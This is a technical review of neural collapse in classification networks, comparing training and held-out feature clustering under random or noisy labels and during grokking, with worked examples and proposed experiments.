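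The difference between two and three layers also affects how to interpret correlations between collapse and accuracy. In a two-layer network with moderately many input coordinates, a high signal-to-noise ratio makes both training collapse and low test error more likely. Collapse and accuracy could therefore be correlated across datasets without either causing the other. In a wide three-layer network, training collapse occurs whatever the signal-to-noise ratio, so the correlation should largely disappear.

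These results concern global minima of shallow networks, and Hong and Ling leave open whether gradient descent reaches them. In *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli study training dynamics and generalisation for networks in the mean-field regime, where layers are so wide that a distribution over neurons can describe them. Test error can vanish only if the classes hardly overlap, since the error floor in the Gaussian example applies to every classifier. Any theorem that combines training collapse with vanishing test error must therefore assume well-separated data, and its conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, which no measurement on the training features can confirm.

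## Random and noisy labels

If we replace every label in a training set with a random one, the labels carry no information about the images, so no classifier can predict the labels of new images better than chance. A network can still reach zero training error by memorising each image's label, and its training features can still collapse. Random labels therefore give the clearest case of training collapse without generalisation.

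### Collapse on random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that ordinary image networks, with their training settings unchanged, can fit random labels on CIFAR-10 perfectly. The networks also reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million images with random labels from 1,000 categories. This only works if the labels stay fixed during training. When *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reshuffled the random labels every epoch, accuracy on them stayed near chance.

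Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) found in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* that networks trained on random labels also collapse. They were testing the unconstrained features model, which leaves out the inputs and therefore predicts the same collapse for random labels as for correct ones. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained four-layer fully connected networks and ResNet-18s of various widths. Wide enough networks reached zero training error. Wider networks tended to have lower training error and collapsed further, as measured by the pseudo-inverse metric and by the arrangement and alignment of the last layer's weights.

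Zhu, Ding and colleagues measured only training features in this experiment. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) came closest to replicating it in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, where they randomised up to 75% of the CIFAR-10 labels. The nearest-class-centre rule still separated the training examples in the last hidden layer, though this is a weaker property than collapse. No later rerun seems to report a held-out variance ratio for fully random labels.

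With correct labels, Zhu, Ding and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. Three optimisers all produced collapse on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the resulting networks differed notably in test accuracy.

### Which labels to give the held-out images

To measure held-out collapse in a network trained on random labels, one first has to decide how to group the new images.

One could draw fresh random labels for the test images, as for the training set. The variance ratio then takes the value expected without class structure, about 1,110 for the CIFAR-10 test set. This happens for every network, including one trained on correct labels, because random labels are independent of anything a network can compute from an image. The result is therefore useful only as a check on the measurement. For instance, it gives the value of the pseudo-inverse metric without class structure, for which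 there is no simple formula.

Using the true labels tests whether the features separate the natural classes, even though the network was never trained on those labels. The class centres must then be the held-out means, because the training centres belong to random labels and none of them corresponds to a natural class such as cats or ships. The shift between training and held-out means is therefore undefined.

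The weak ratio needs no labels. It tests whether new images gather around K points, whatever those points represent.

The table compares two hypothetical ten-class networks that have collapsed completely in training. Both map every held-out image exactly to one of the ten points onto which the training images collapsed. The network trained on true labels maps 10% of held-out images to the wrong point, spread evenly over the other nine. The network trained on random labels maps them to points unrelated to their true classes. Each held-out class has 1,000 images.

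| Held-out measurement | Trained on true labels | Trained on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ratio, fresh random labels | about 1,110 | about 1,110 |
| Strong ratio, true labels | 0.27 | about 1,110 |
| Weak ratio | 0 | 0 |

Only the true labels distinguish these networks. In practice, a network trained on random labels probably won't send every new image to one of the points, because a new image can resemble several training images with different labels. The weak ratio would then be above zero.

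### Natural classes after random-label training

Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, measured how well the features of networks trained on random labels predict the true labels. For each test image, they found the 20 training images with the nearest features and predicted the class from those images' true labels. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 40.6% before training, 12.4% after training on random labels and 83.6% after training on correct labels. Training on random labels thus removed most of the class structure that an untrained network preserves. In the network trained on random labels, accuracy fell with depth, from 34.3% in the earliest layer they measured to 10.5%, about chance, in the last two.

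When Anagnostidis and colleagues augmented the training images by randomly cropping, flipping, recolouring and blending them, accuracy on true labels rose to 76.2%, and the network still fitted all the random labels on the original images. They argue that the network lacks the capacity to memorise every altered version of every image separately, so it has to learn features that stay stable under the alterations, and these features also help to tell natural classes apart. Learning took much longer with augmentation, with no visible progress for up to 3,000 epochs and then rapid improvement.

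The 76.2% comes from a layer before the last hidden one. The network ended in a small extra module, where accuracy on the true labels fell to chance and accuracy on the random labels became high. Measuring held-out collapse on the vectors that enter the final classifier would therefore miss the class structure in earlier layers. Nearest-neighbour accuracy also doesn't determine the variance ratio, since images can have neighbours from their own class even when the class is widely spread.

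*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) discusses how earlier layers generalise while later ones specialise. It reports that pre-training on random labels can help or harm later training on fresh images.

### Labels that are half predictable

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two, which gave 20 partly random labels. A network can learn to recognise a cat, but it has to memorise which of the two cat labels an image has. The features first formed 10 clusters that matched the natural classes. After accuracy on the training set reached 100%, they collapsed into 20 clusters that matched the labels.

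With these labels, some held-out measurements can depend heavily on whether images are grouped by the 20 labels or the ten classes. Suppose a network has collapsed onto a 20-point simplex frame, and each held-out image lands at random on one of its class's two points. Accuracy is 50% on the 20 labels and 100% on the ten classes, but the strong ratio is 1.11 for both groupings. The pseudo-inverse metric is almost zero with the ten classes, because the spread lies in directions where the class means do not differ. With the 20 labels and 500 test images for each, it would usually exceed 1,000, because the two labels of each class have nearly the same held-out mean.

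In another experiment, Yang and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs and trained networks on the five labels. The features collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster still contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. They clustered the features to reconstruct ten labels, then trained a linear classifier on those labels that reached over 93% accuracy on the original test classes. The small spread that remained after training collapse still carried information about the natural classes.

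### How memorised errors widen the held-out spread

Real datasets usually have some wrong labels among mostly correct ones. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, studied how memorising the wrong labels affects held-out features. They trained fully connected networks with nine hidden layers on two-class subsets of MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and measured the pseudo-inverse metric on test images. They call this value dilation.

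The noise level is the share of training labels redrawn at random, and it ranged from 2.5% to 40%. With two classes, half of the redrawn labels stay correct by chance, so the share of labels that were actually wrong ranged from about 1.25% to 20%.

The memorisation score is the sum, over training images with redrawn labels, of the distance from each image's feature to the mean test feature of its true class. For a cat mislabelled as a dog, this distance is small if the network maps the image close to other cats, and large if it has learned to map that particular image to the dogs.

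With cross-entropy, the square root of the held-out metric rose roughly in proportion to the memorisation score on all four datasets, as long as the score was not too large. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in each label, followed nearly the same line. But at the same noise level it produced less memorisation, less held-out spread and nearly always higher test accuracy. Experiments with three, five and ten classes gave a similar but less regular pattern.

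Memorisation and spread both increase with the noise level, so we would expect them to correlate even if neither caused the other. The shared line is better evidence for a link, because changing the loss moves both together. However, squared error and a variant of label smoothing followed different lines, so memorisation alone does not determine the spread. Some of the increase in spread must also come directly from misclassified test images, and Nguyen and colleagues do not separate this contribution from the rest.

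Their theoretical model assumes this proportional relationship instead of deriving it. Let $D$ be the distance between the two class centres, $r$ the standard deviation of correctly labelled examples around their centre, $\eta$ the noise level and $d$ the distance that mislabelled examples have moved from their true class's centre. The model requires

$$\eta\, d\le C\,\frac{r}{D}$$

for a constant $C$. Moving the mislabelled examples all the way to the other centre means $d=D$, so the relative spread $r/D$ must be at least $\eta D/C$. Under their assumptions, label smoothing produces shorter features and a smaller $D$, so it needs less spread. They prove that, for two classes and sufficiently low noise, the best solution has a smaller relative spread under label smoothing than under cross-entropy.

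This argument depends on measuring memorisation in absolute units. If the model used $d/D$ instead of $d$, full memorisation would require the same relative spread under both losses. The memorisation scores in the experiments also depend on feature scale, while the held-out metric does not, so the lower held-out spread under label smoothing is stronger evidence than the lower memorisation score.

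Nguyen and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on all ten classes of each dataset and reported test accuracy. Label smoothing had a higher average accuracy than cross-entropy in all 24 comparisons with noisy labels, but in only five of the eight with clean labels. On CIFAR-10, raising the noise level from zero to 30% lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.5% to 52.5% with cross-entropy and from 78.9% to 55.3% with label smoothing. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and many of the differences between the losses are smaller than the variation between runs.

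A simulation in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) suggests that a network first learns the signal shared by examples of the same class, and later memorises the individual details of examples, especially mislabelled ones. The simulation used 100 training examples and flipped each label with a probability of 10%.

### The layer at which classes separate

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul looked for signs of memorisation in the earlier layers. They define a network's effective depth as the first layer in which the nearest-class-centre rule misclassifies at most a chosen share of the training examples. If no layer qualifies, they use the last hidden layer.

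The experiments used convolutional networks with ten hidden layers, trained on partly randomised labels. On MNIST, with an allowed error of 1%, the effective depth was 5 with correct labels and 10 when 2% of the labels were random. On CIFAR-10, with an allowed error of 2%, randomising 10% or 25% of the labels changed the effective depth by about one layer. The text gives depths of 5 and 6, but its description of the layers implies 6 and at least 7. The MNIST network had 50 channels per layer, compared with 400 for the CIFAR-10 network, so it may have needed more layers to fit a few wrong labels.

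The last hidden layer separated the training classes in all these networks, so that layer alone would not have shown the difference. Effective depth does show it, and can be measured using only training data. But a harder dataset can also require more layers, so a large effective depth isn't by itself a sign of wrong labels. On test images, wrong training labels also tended to harm the nearest-class-centre rule applied to intermediate layers less than they harmed the network's own predictions.

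Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul turn the comparison into a bound on test error. They take two labelled samples of equal size and train a network on the first. Let $d_{\text{net}}$ be its effective depth, averaged over random initialisations. Let $d_{\min}(p)$ be the smallest depth at which any network of the same type could separate both samples after a share $p$ of the second sample's labels had become wrong. The expected test error is at most

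$$P\big[d_{\text{net}}\ge d_{\min}(p)\big]+(1+\alpha)\,p+\delta_1+\delta_2$$

where $\alpha$ is a margin and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the probabilities that two assumptions fail.

The second sample's labels are replaced with the network's own predictions. If 20% of those predictions are wrong, the network fits a sample with 20% wrong labels at its existing depth. That would be surprising if fitting even 10% wrong labels normally requires a deeper network. The bound therefore compares the network with others that have to memorise wrong labels, and it avoids the weight norms that made the earlier gap terms large.

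For an MNIST network with a test error of 0.75%, the reported bound was 10% with $p$ set to 10%, but 105% with $p$ set to 5%. The best bound was 20% for a FashionMNIST network with an error of 10%, and 66% for a 16-layer CIFAR-10 network with an error of 27%. The bounds below 100% are loose but informative. The smallest of five older bounds for the MNIST network was about 3,900, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

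However, the bound's assumptions are demanding. The reported 10% equals $p$ exactly, so it leaves out $\alpha$ and both failure probabilities. Nobody can search all possible weights to find $d_{\min}(p)$, and estimates from trained networks can only be too high, which makes the bound look better than it is. The proof also requires errors to be spread evenly across the wrong classes, which is doubtful for CIFAR-10 because the fully connected network's errors in Kothapalli's comparison were uneven.

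### Telling memorisation from other causes

When the training ratio is near zero and the held-out ratio with true labels is near the value expected for features with no class structure, the network has fit its training labels without learning features that separate the natural classes. Random labels produce this pattern most clearly. A held-out ratio only moderately higher than the training ratio is much harder to interpret, because it can result from a few memorised label errors or from problems unrelated to labels.

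If the correct labels of the training images are known, one can measure the training ratio under both the given and the correct labels. Suppose 20% of the labels in a two-class training set are wrong, evenly in both classes. A network that ignores the errors and maps every image to a single point for its true class has a ratio of 1.78 under the given labels and 0 under the correct ones. If it memorises every error, the two values are reversed. Real networks may fall in between. *Measuring Memory and Generalization as Separable Geometric Channels* (2026), a preprint, reports that training examples with flipped labels stayed scattered outside the class clusters.

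The held-out labels also need checking. A held-out set from the same source will usually contain the same kinds of label errors, and these raise the held-out ratio even if the network maps every new image to the point for its true class.

Too little training data can widen the gap between training and held-out collapse even when the labels are correct, as Hui and colleagues found with smaller subsets of CIFAR-10. Adding data should narrow a gap with this cause. Adding data can't help when all the labels are random, but it may help when only some are wrong, so a narrower gap doesn't rule out memorised errors. A more direct test is to correct the labels, retrain on the same images and see whether the held-out ratio falls.

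A shift in the data between training and testing can also raise the held-out ratio, as the different mix of backgrounds in Waterbirds could. If the ratio is low on images set aside from the training source before training but high on the new data, the shift is the more likely cause. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) discusses a hypothesis linking such a gap to collapse itself, in which networks generalise less well to unfamiliar distributions as their deeper layers compress features more. If that is right, two networks with equally low ratios on images from the training source could still differ on shifted data, depending on how much their deeper layers compress.

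## Following both measures through training

Comparing finished networks can show whether training collapse and held-out accuracy are correlated, but not which comes first. The order is also hard to see within an ordinary run, because held-out accuracy rises while the network is still fitting its training set. It is easier to see in grokking, where held-out accuracy stays low long after training accuracy has reached its maximum, and then rises. If training collapse is complete when the network first fits its training set, it can't by itself explain a rise in held-out accuracy many thousands of steps later. Two groups have measured collapse throughout such runs and disagree about when it happens.

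### MNIST with enlarged initial weights

Sakamoto and Sato produced grokking in a network with four layers of weights by making the initial weights eight times larger than usual. They trained it on 1,000 MNIST images, about 100 per digit, for 300,000 steps of AdamW, or 30,000 passes through the data. They repeated the training with several strengths of weight decay and five random seeds.

The last hidden layer's features pass through three layers of enlarged weights, so they start out roughly 8³ = 512 times longer. Weight decay then shortens them during training. This would reduce the within-class variance even if the features kept the same relative positions, but uniform shrinkage doesn't change RNC1, which divides by the squared length of the longest feature.

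At every strength of weight decay, RNC1 on the training images fell when test accuracy rose, rather than when training accuracy saturated. The condition number of the class means fell towards 1 at almost the same time. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier and shortened the delay between fitting and generalising. The pattern was the same on FashionMNIST.

The evidence about unseen images comes from plots of individual margins at two points in training. For the digits 0 and 1, an image's margin is its feature's signed distance from the boundary between them:

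$$\frac{\langle w_0-w_1,\,h\rangle+b_0-b_1}{\|w_0-w_1\|}$$

In the early plot, the training images of the two digits are separated. The unseen images have shifted towards the correct side on average, but they are so spread out that many are misclassified. By step 100,000, the training images of each digit have gathered almost at a point, and the unseen images are less spread out. Training accuracy is 100% at this step, and test accuracy is 88%. The pairs 4/5 and 8/9 behave similarly.

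These margins are not divided by the length of the features, so their spread matters only relative to their average. If the margins for unseen images of a digit have standard deviation $s$ and a mean $m$ on the correct side, Cantelli's inequality limits the share of those images on the wrong side to $s^2/(s^2+m^2)$. Plotting $s^2/m^2$ at every checkpoint, for training and test images, would have allowed a direct comparison over time instead of two snapshots.

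At step 100,000, the test error is 12% and strong held-out collapse is still incomplete. The reference ratio for evenly spread errors at that rate is 0.33.

### Why collapse can lag behind fitting

Theorem 4.3, which Sakamoto and Sato base on work by Jacot and co-authors, gives a reason for the delay. It applies to gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on the squared error plus a weight-decay penalty of strength $\lambda$. Let $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ be small targets. If $\lambda$ is small enough relative to $\epsilon_1$, and $\eta$ relative to $\epsilon_2$, then up to constants

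$$\tau_1\approx\frac1\eta\log\frac1{\epsilon_1},\qquad \tau_2\approx\frac1{\lambda\eta}\log\frac1{\epsilon_2}$$

steps are enough to bring the penalised loss below $\epsilon_1$ and RNC1 below a constant times $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$, respectively. The time for fitting does not depend on weight decay, while the time for collapse grows as its inverse. Halving $\lambda$ doubles $\tau_2$ and leaves $\tau_1$ unchanged.

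The factor $1/\lambda$ comes from the last two weight matrices. Let $V$ be the matrix that produces the features and $W$ the final classifier. The theorem assumes that no activation function follows $V$, so an input $z$ to that layer has the feature $Vz$ and the scores $WVz$. The proof tracks the imbalance between the two matrices,

$$D=W^\top W-VV^\top$$

The loss depends on $W$ and $V$ only through their product, and its effects on the two terms of $D$ cancel exactly when the steps are very small. Weight decay shrinks both terms at the same rate, so after $\tau$ steps

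$$D(\tau)\approx e^{-2\lambda\eta\tau}D(0)$$

Removing 99% of the imbalance takes about $2.3/(\lambda\eta)$ steps. With a step size of 0.001, that is 230,000 steps for a weight decay of 0.01 and 23,000 for 0.1.

Once the imbalance is gone, $VV^\top=W^\top W$, so $V$ can only produce features in directions that $W$ uses. Two examples with the same scores must then have the same feature. A network with zero squared error on the training set gives every training example in a class the same scores, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so they all have the same feature.

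This argument also shows which spread disappears. After exact fitting but before balance, two training examples of a class can have different features only in directions that $W$ maps to zero, because their scores are already equal. The later collapse removes this spread without changing any training score. But held-out errors come from spread in directions that change the scores. Theorem 4.3 does not cover held-out features, and Theorem 4.1, which is meant to connect them to the training features, is even looser with 100 examples per class than with the full MNIST training set.

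The theorem also gives only upper limits on the two times, so collapse can happen much sooner. Sakamoto and Sato found such a case when they trained a convolutional network on MNIST with enlarged weights in its fully connected layers. The training features had already collapsed considerably when the network first fitted the training set, and test accuracy rose together with training accuracy. They suggest that convolution helps the network extract useful features while it is still fitting the training set.

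The grokking network doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Its first hidden layer has 200 units, when the theorem requires at least one per training example. It also uses ReLU, whose slope can be zero, and was trained with AdamW. The experiment therefore supports the predicted direction of weight decay's effect but doesn't test the formula. Varying weight decay also doesn't isolate collapse as the cause of generalisation, because it changes the size of all the weights, which could affect test accuracy in other ways.

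### Modular arithmetic

*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, by Han, Adilova and colleagues, reports a different order of events. They trained a two-layer transformer to compute sums such as $x+y$ modulo a number $p$, using half of the pairs for training and half for validation. They used AdamW with a weight decay of 1.0 for a million steps and averaged the results over three seeds.

Their clustering measure sums the CDNV over all pairs of classes, but uses the total squared distance in each class instead of the average. With $K$ classes of $n$ training examples, it equals $K(K-1)n$ times the average CDNV, or 450,000 times for the full CIFAR-10 training set. This factor is constant within a run, so it changes the scale of the curve but not its timing.

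The clustering measure was already falling while the transformer memorised its training pairs, and it fell sharply when validation accuracy began to rise. Relative flatness stayed high during memorisation and dropped only around the start of generalisation. Han, Adilova and colleagues conclude that flatness is the better indicator of when generalisation begins.

Relative flatness measures how sharply the training loss curves when one layer's weights change. If $w_s$ is row $s$ of the weight matrix and $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to rows $s$ and $s'$, it is

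$$\kappa=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_{s,s'})$$

Despite the name, a low value means a flat loss. The formula includes the weights because curvature by itself depends on scale. Multiplying the features by ten and dividing the weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies the curvature by 100. The inner products of the weights cancel this change.

For the final layer and cross-entropy, they compute an upper bound instead, which for one example with predicted probabilities $p$ is

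$$\|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\,(1-\|p\|^2)$$

The last factor is 0.48 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.02 for 0.99 and 0.01. The bound can therefore drop because the network becomes more confident on its training examples, or because its weights or features shrink. With such strong weight decay, shrinking weights could explain part of the drop. Relative flatness is also measured on training data, so its good timing in this run doesn't show what happened to the validation features.

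Han, Adilova and colleagues also prove that collapse can lead to flatness. Suppose the features have collapsed completely onto a simplex frame whose centred means have length $M$, and each weight vector is $c$ times its centred mean. If the uncentred means are no longer than $M$, relative flatness is at most about

$$c^2K^3M^4\,e^{-cM^2K/(K-1)}$$

when $c$ is large. For ten classes and $M=1$, this limit is 1.5 at $c=10$ and below 0.0001 at $c=20$, although the features are identical in both cases. Continued training with cross-entropy tends to increase $c$, so collapsed networks usually become flat, but collapse alone does not guarantee it.

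### Penalising clustering

Timing can't settle whether collapse is needed, so Han, Adilova and colleagues also tried to prevent it. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the loss

$$\text{cross-entropy}-\lambda\times\text{clustering measure}$$

which rewards the network for spreading out each class and moving the class means closer together. With $\lambda=0.001$, the clustering measure fell briefly and then rose for the rest of the 250 epochs, and the angles between class means moved away from those of a simplex frame. Training accuracy still approached 100%, and validation accuracy stayed at about 78%, as without the penalty. The results are averages over three seeds.

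This is good evidence that a network can reach its usual accuracy without tight clusters in the training features, but only in a fairly narrow setting. Of the five penalty strengths they tried, the three weakest had almost no effect and the strongest made training unstable. They also trained a ResNet-18 adapted to small images, using random cropping and flipping, and it reached 94% validation accuracy. In this network, a penalty of 0.001 no longer made the clustering measure rise. The evidence therefore comes only from the less accurate network, which had a 22% error rate.

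The penalty also includes spread that cannot affect predictions. A ResNet-18 has 512 feature coordinates, but the differences between ten scores depend on at most nine directions. A network can increase the clustering measure by spreading its features in the other 503 directions, which are irrelevant to the prediction, as the second coordinate was in the two-class example. The changed angles show that the penalty also affected the class means, so this spread can't be the whole explanation. Measuring the directional CDNV on training and validation images would show how much of the added spread lay along the lines between class means.

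According to the abstract on the paper's NeurIPS page, networks encouraged to collapse generalise equally well, but the paper reports experiments only with the penalty against clustering.

A corresponding penalty against flatness did reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy stayed near 60% until they removed the penalty at epoch 200, then recovered to about 78%. They also raised the learning rate tenfold and introduced weight decay at that point, so these changes may also have contributed to the recovery. Their additional runs weaken the claim that flatness is necessary. With a weaker penalty, the relative flatness measure stayed high, but validation accuracy was only slightly below 78%.

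Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, later reused the clustering penalty on the same network and dataset with $\lambda=0.001$. They don't report the penalised network's accuracy, so their experiment doesn't replicate the main result. They compare the penalised network with an ordinary one using a different measure of geometry and find nearly identical curves. They also write that the penalty pushes class means apart, but the loss above decreases as class means move closer together.

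### Task, metric and normalisation

The two grokking experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the timing.

| | Sakamoto and Sato | Han, Adilova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | MNIST, 1,000 training images | Modular arithmetic, half of all pairs |
| Network | Fully connected, enlarged initial weights | Two-layer transformer |
| Measure | RNC1 | Clustering measure |
| Divisor | Squared length of the longest feature | Squared distance between class means |
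| Seeds | Five | Three |
| Training measure first falls | As test accuracy rises | During memorisation |

Sakamoto and Sato attribute the disagreement to the divisor. Fitting the training set moves the class means apart, which lowers the clustering measure even if the classes don't contract. RNC1 is meant to respond only to contraction.

An invented example shows that this could happen. Two classes have means at $(m,0)$ and $(-m,0)$, and the second coordinate of every feature is $s$ or $-s$ with equal probability. As the network fits the training data, $m$ increases from 0.1 to 0.5. Later training reduces $s$ from 1 to 0.1.

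| Stage | $m$ | $s$ | CDNV | RNC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fitting | 0.1 | 1 | 25 | 0.99 |
| After fitting | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| After contraction | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

During fitting, the CDNV falls by 96% and RNC1 by only 19%. If held-out accuracy rose in the last stage, collapse would appear to begin much too early on a plot of the CDNV but at the right time on a plot of RNC1.

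It is unknown whether this explains the transformer's curve, because nobody has plotted the within-class variance and the distances between means separately for that run. Sakamoto and Sato exclude modular arithmetic from their study because, they argue, its outputs are ordered numbers and the task is closer to regression.

Their additional experiments also show that RNC1 does not always track test accuracy better than the variance ratio does. In a one-layer vision transformer trained on MNIST, which did not grok, RNC1 and test accuracy followed different trends, while the variance ratio fell as accuracy improved. They explain that the class means were not yet far enough apart early in training, and RNC1 does not measure that separation. The measure that best tracks accuracy may be the one that includes whichever happens last, contraction or separation.

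The task itself may also matter. Torkamani and colleagues followed a third measure through grokking on addition modulo 37, and the training curve again moved before held-out accuracy did. Their measure starts from the magnitude potential of a point $z$ with respect to a set $X$,

$$\rho(z,X)=\sum_{x\in X}a_x\,e^{-t\,\|z-x\|}$$

where $t$ sets the distance scale and the weights $a_x$ make the potential exactly 1 at every point of $X$. They divide a point's potential with respect to its own class by its potential with respect to the whole training set, leaving the point itself out if it is a training example. The ratio is close to 1 when training examples of the same class surround the point and other classes are far away.

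They trained a small fully connected network on 70% of the 703 possible pairs. The training pairs' average ratio rose before validation accuracy did, and the validation pairs' average ratio rose as validation accuracy began to climb sharply. They report similar dynamics in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113.

Of the three studies, this one comes closest to following training and held-out collapse together. But Torkamani and colleagues apply the measure to the network's scores instead of its features, so the measure excludes spread that the final layer removes. It also compares validation points with training points, so the result reflects both their spread and any shift between the two sets. Because $t$ is fixed during a run, the ratio can change when all the scores grow or shrink together.

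### The missing test

Sakamoto and Sato don't plot their collapse measure on held-out features over time, in the main text or the appendices, and neither do Han, Adilova and colleagues. The closest measurements are the margin snapshots on MNIST and, for modular arithmetic, a score of how well the training features represent the data distribution. That score began to improve when validation accuracy first rose, but it doesn't measure the spread within each class.

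The missing test is to save checkpoints throughout a grokking run and compute the training and held-out variance ratios at each one, using class centres from the same checkpoint. The within-class variance, the distances between class means, the directional CDNV and the shift from the training means should also be recorded. Computing RNC1 and the clustering measure from the same features would remove the difference in metrics. Both groups have published their code, so this would mostly require extra evaluation passes.

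Matching the sample sizes is especially important on MNIST, where the training set has about 100 images per digit and the test set about 1,000. With this imbalance, sampling bias lowers the training ratio more than the held-out ratio. In the modular arithmetic experiment, the even split already gives the two sets similar class sizes.

Sakamoto and Sato's account predicts that the training and held-out variances will fall together when held-out accuracy rises, and that changing the weight decay will change the timing of all three. If training collapse is instead a by-product of fitting, the training ratio could fall during memorisation while the held-out ratio stays high. Both ratios could also fall early while held-out accuracy stays low. In that case, the shift from the training means would show whether the held-out examples had gathered in the wrong places.

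If the held-out ratio falls exactly when accuracy rises, that would be weak evidence that collapse causes generalisation, because fewer errors automatically lower the ratio. For ten classes, a rise in accuracy from 30% to 88% lowers the reference ratio from 19 to 0.33, so the measured and reference ratios should be shown together at every checkpoint.

A held-out ratio that falls before accuracy rises is more interesting, but it can also have a trivial cause. Accuracy counts an example only when its correct class scores higher than every other class, so it responds late to gradual improvement. Suppose there are 97 classes, every score varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the correct class's average score is higher than the others by $\delta$. Then the relative spread is $1/\delta^2$.

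| $\delta$ | Relative spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 92% |

The relative spread falls by three quarters while accuracy rises only from 3% to 8%. Held-out loss and the average held-out margin also change gradually, so they are fairer comparisons than accuracy. The held-out ratio would add new information only if it started to fall before the loss and margin improved.

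Even if the curves changed in a clear order, the earlier changes might not cause the later ones, because weight decay could cause them all at different times. A more direct experiment would keep weight decay fixed and add a penalty that either encourages or prevents contraction after the network has fitted its training set. If contraction of the training features causes grokking, encouraging contraction should make held-out accuracy rise earlier, and preventing it should delay the rise. Applying the penalty only to directions that the final layer uses would keep the network from satisfying it by spreading features in directions that don't affect its predictions.

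## What a low held-out value does and does not imply

Hui and colleagues treat strong held-out collapse as sufficient for good accuracy, because each new example's feature then identifies its class. But accuracy also requires the network's last layer to assign these features to the right classes, and the last layer of the network that swapped its two classes did not do this.

A small positive ratio gives a similar but weaker guarantee. For two mirror-image classes with the boundary midway between their means, a ratio of 0.05 limits the error to 4.8%. Weak collapse gives no guarantee, because a network can send new examples to the K points at random.

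A network can have good held-out accuracy without either form of collapse. Suppose it maps every held-out example of one class to +1 and every example of the other to −1. We then add a second feature coordinate that varies evenly between −10 and 10, perhaps with image brightness, and that the classifier ignores. Accuracy stays at 100%, but the strong ratio rises from 0 to 33 and the weak ratio from 0 to 0.37. A high strong ratio is therefore compatible with any accuracy, although a low one limits the error.

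### Changing the features but not the predictions

Hui and colleagues produce weak collapse without changing any prediction by replacing each feature with a one-hot code, a vector of length K with a 1 in the position of the predicted class and 0 everywhere else.

The strong ratio of the new network depends only on which classes it confuses. Let $p_c$ be the list of shares of class $c$ that the network assigns to each of the K classes. This list is also the mean one-hot code of class $c$, and every code has length 1, so the strong ratio is

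$$\frac{\mathrm{avg}_c\,(1-\|p_c\|^2)}{\mathrm{avg}_c\,\|p_c-\bar p\|^2}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_c$. With ten classes and 10% errors, spread evenly, this gives 0.27, the same as the error-only reference value. If the original network had a ratio of 0.9, the construction would reduce it by 70% without correcting a single error.

Nobody would add such layers to a network by accident, but networks can easily differ in the scale of individual feature coordinates. Multiplying one coordinate by ten and dividing the classifier's weights on it by ten leaves every score unchanged. In a network with ReLU features, this only requires changing the weights into and out of one hidden unit.

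Suppose two classes have means at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Within each class, the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 0.1 and 1.

| Second coordinate | Variance ratio | Pseudo-inverse metric |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by ten | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Unchanged | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Multiplied by ten | 0.99 | 0.49 |

All three rows describe the same classifier. The pseudo-inverse metric is unaffected by such changes only when the class means differ in every direction of feature space. This requires more classes than feature coordinates, which is rare in image networks.

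Weight decay limits the problem by favouring a particular balance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Two networks with the same architecture and training settings should therefore have fairly similar scales. Comparing networks trained with different optimisers or strengths of weight decay is riskier. Computing the ratio on the network's scores as well as its features would help, since rescaling a feature coordinate doesn't change the scores.

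### What the ratio adds to accuracy

Computing the strong ratio requires labels, and the same labels give the accuracy. Hui and colleagues warn that a model with lower test error can be expected to have lower held-out variance, so a correlation between the ratio and accuracy isn't surprising. To be worth measuring, the ratio should predict something that accuracy doesn't, such as performance on shifted images or on another task.

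One way to test this is to train many networks on the same data and compare those with nearly equal held-out accuracy. If the ratio adds information, the networks with lower ratios should do better on the later outcome. The anti-clustering penalty that Han, Adilova and colleagues used can produce networks with similar accuracy but different geometry.

Another way is to use all the networks in a regression. Let $A$ be a network's held-out accuracy, $R$ its strong ratio and $Y$ the later outcome:

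$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_1A+\beta_2\log R+\text{error}$$

The ratio adds information if including $\log R$ improves predictions for networks left out of the fit. A strong correlation between $R$ and $Y$ is not enough. Suppose accuracy correlates at 0.9 with $Y$ and −0.9 with $\log R$. Even if the ratio adds nothing beyond accuracy, $\log R$ will correlate at −0.81 with $Y$. If that correlation were −0.85 instead, adding the ratio would raise the explained share of the variance in $Y$ only from 81% to 81.8%.

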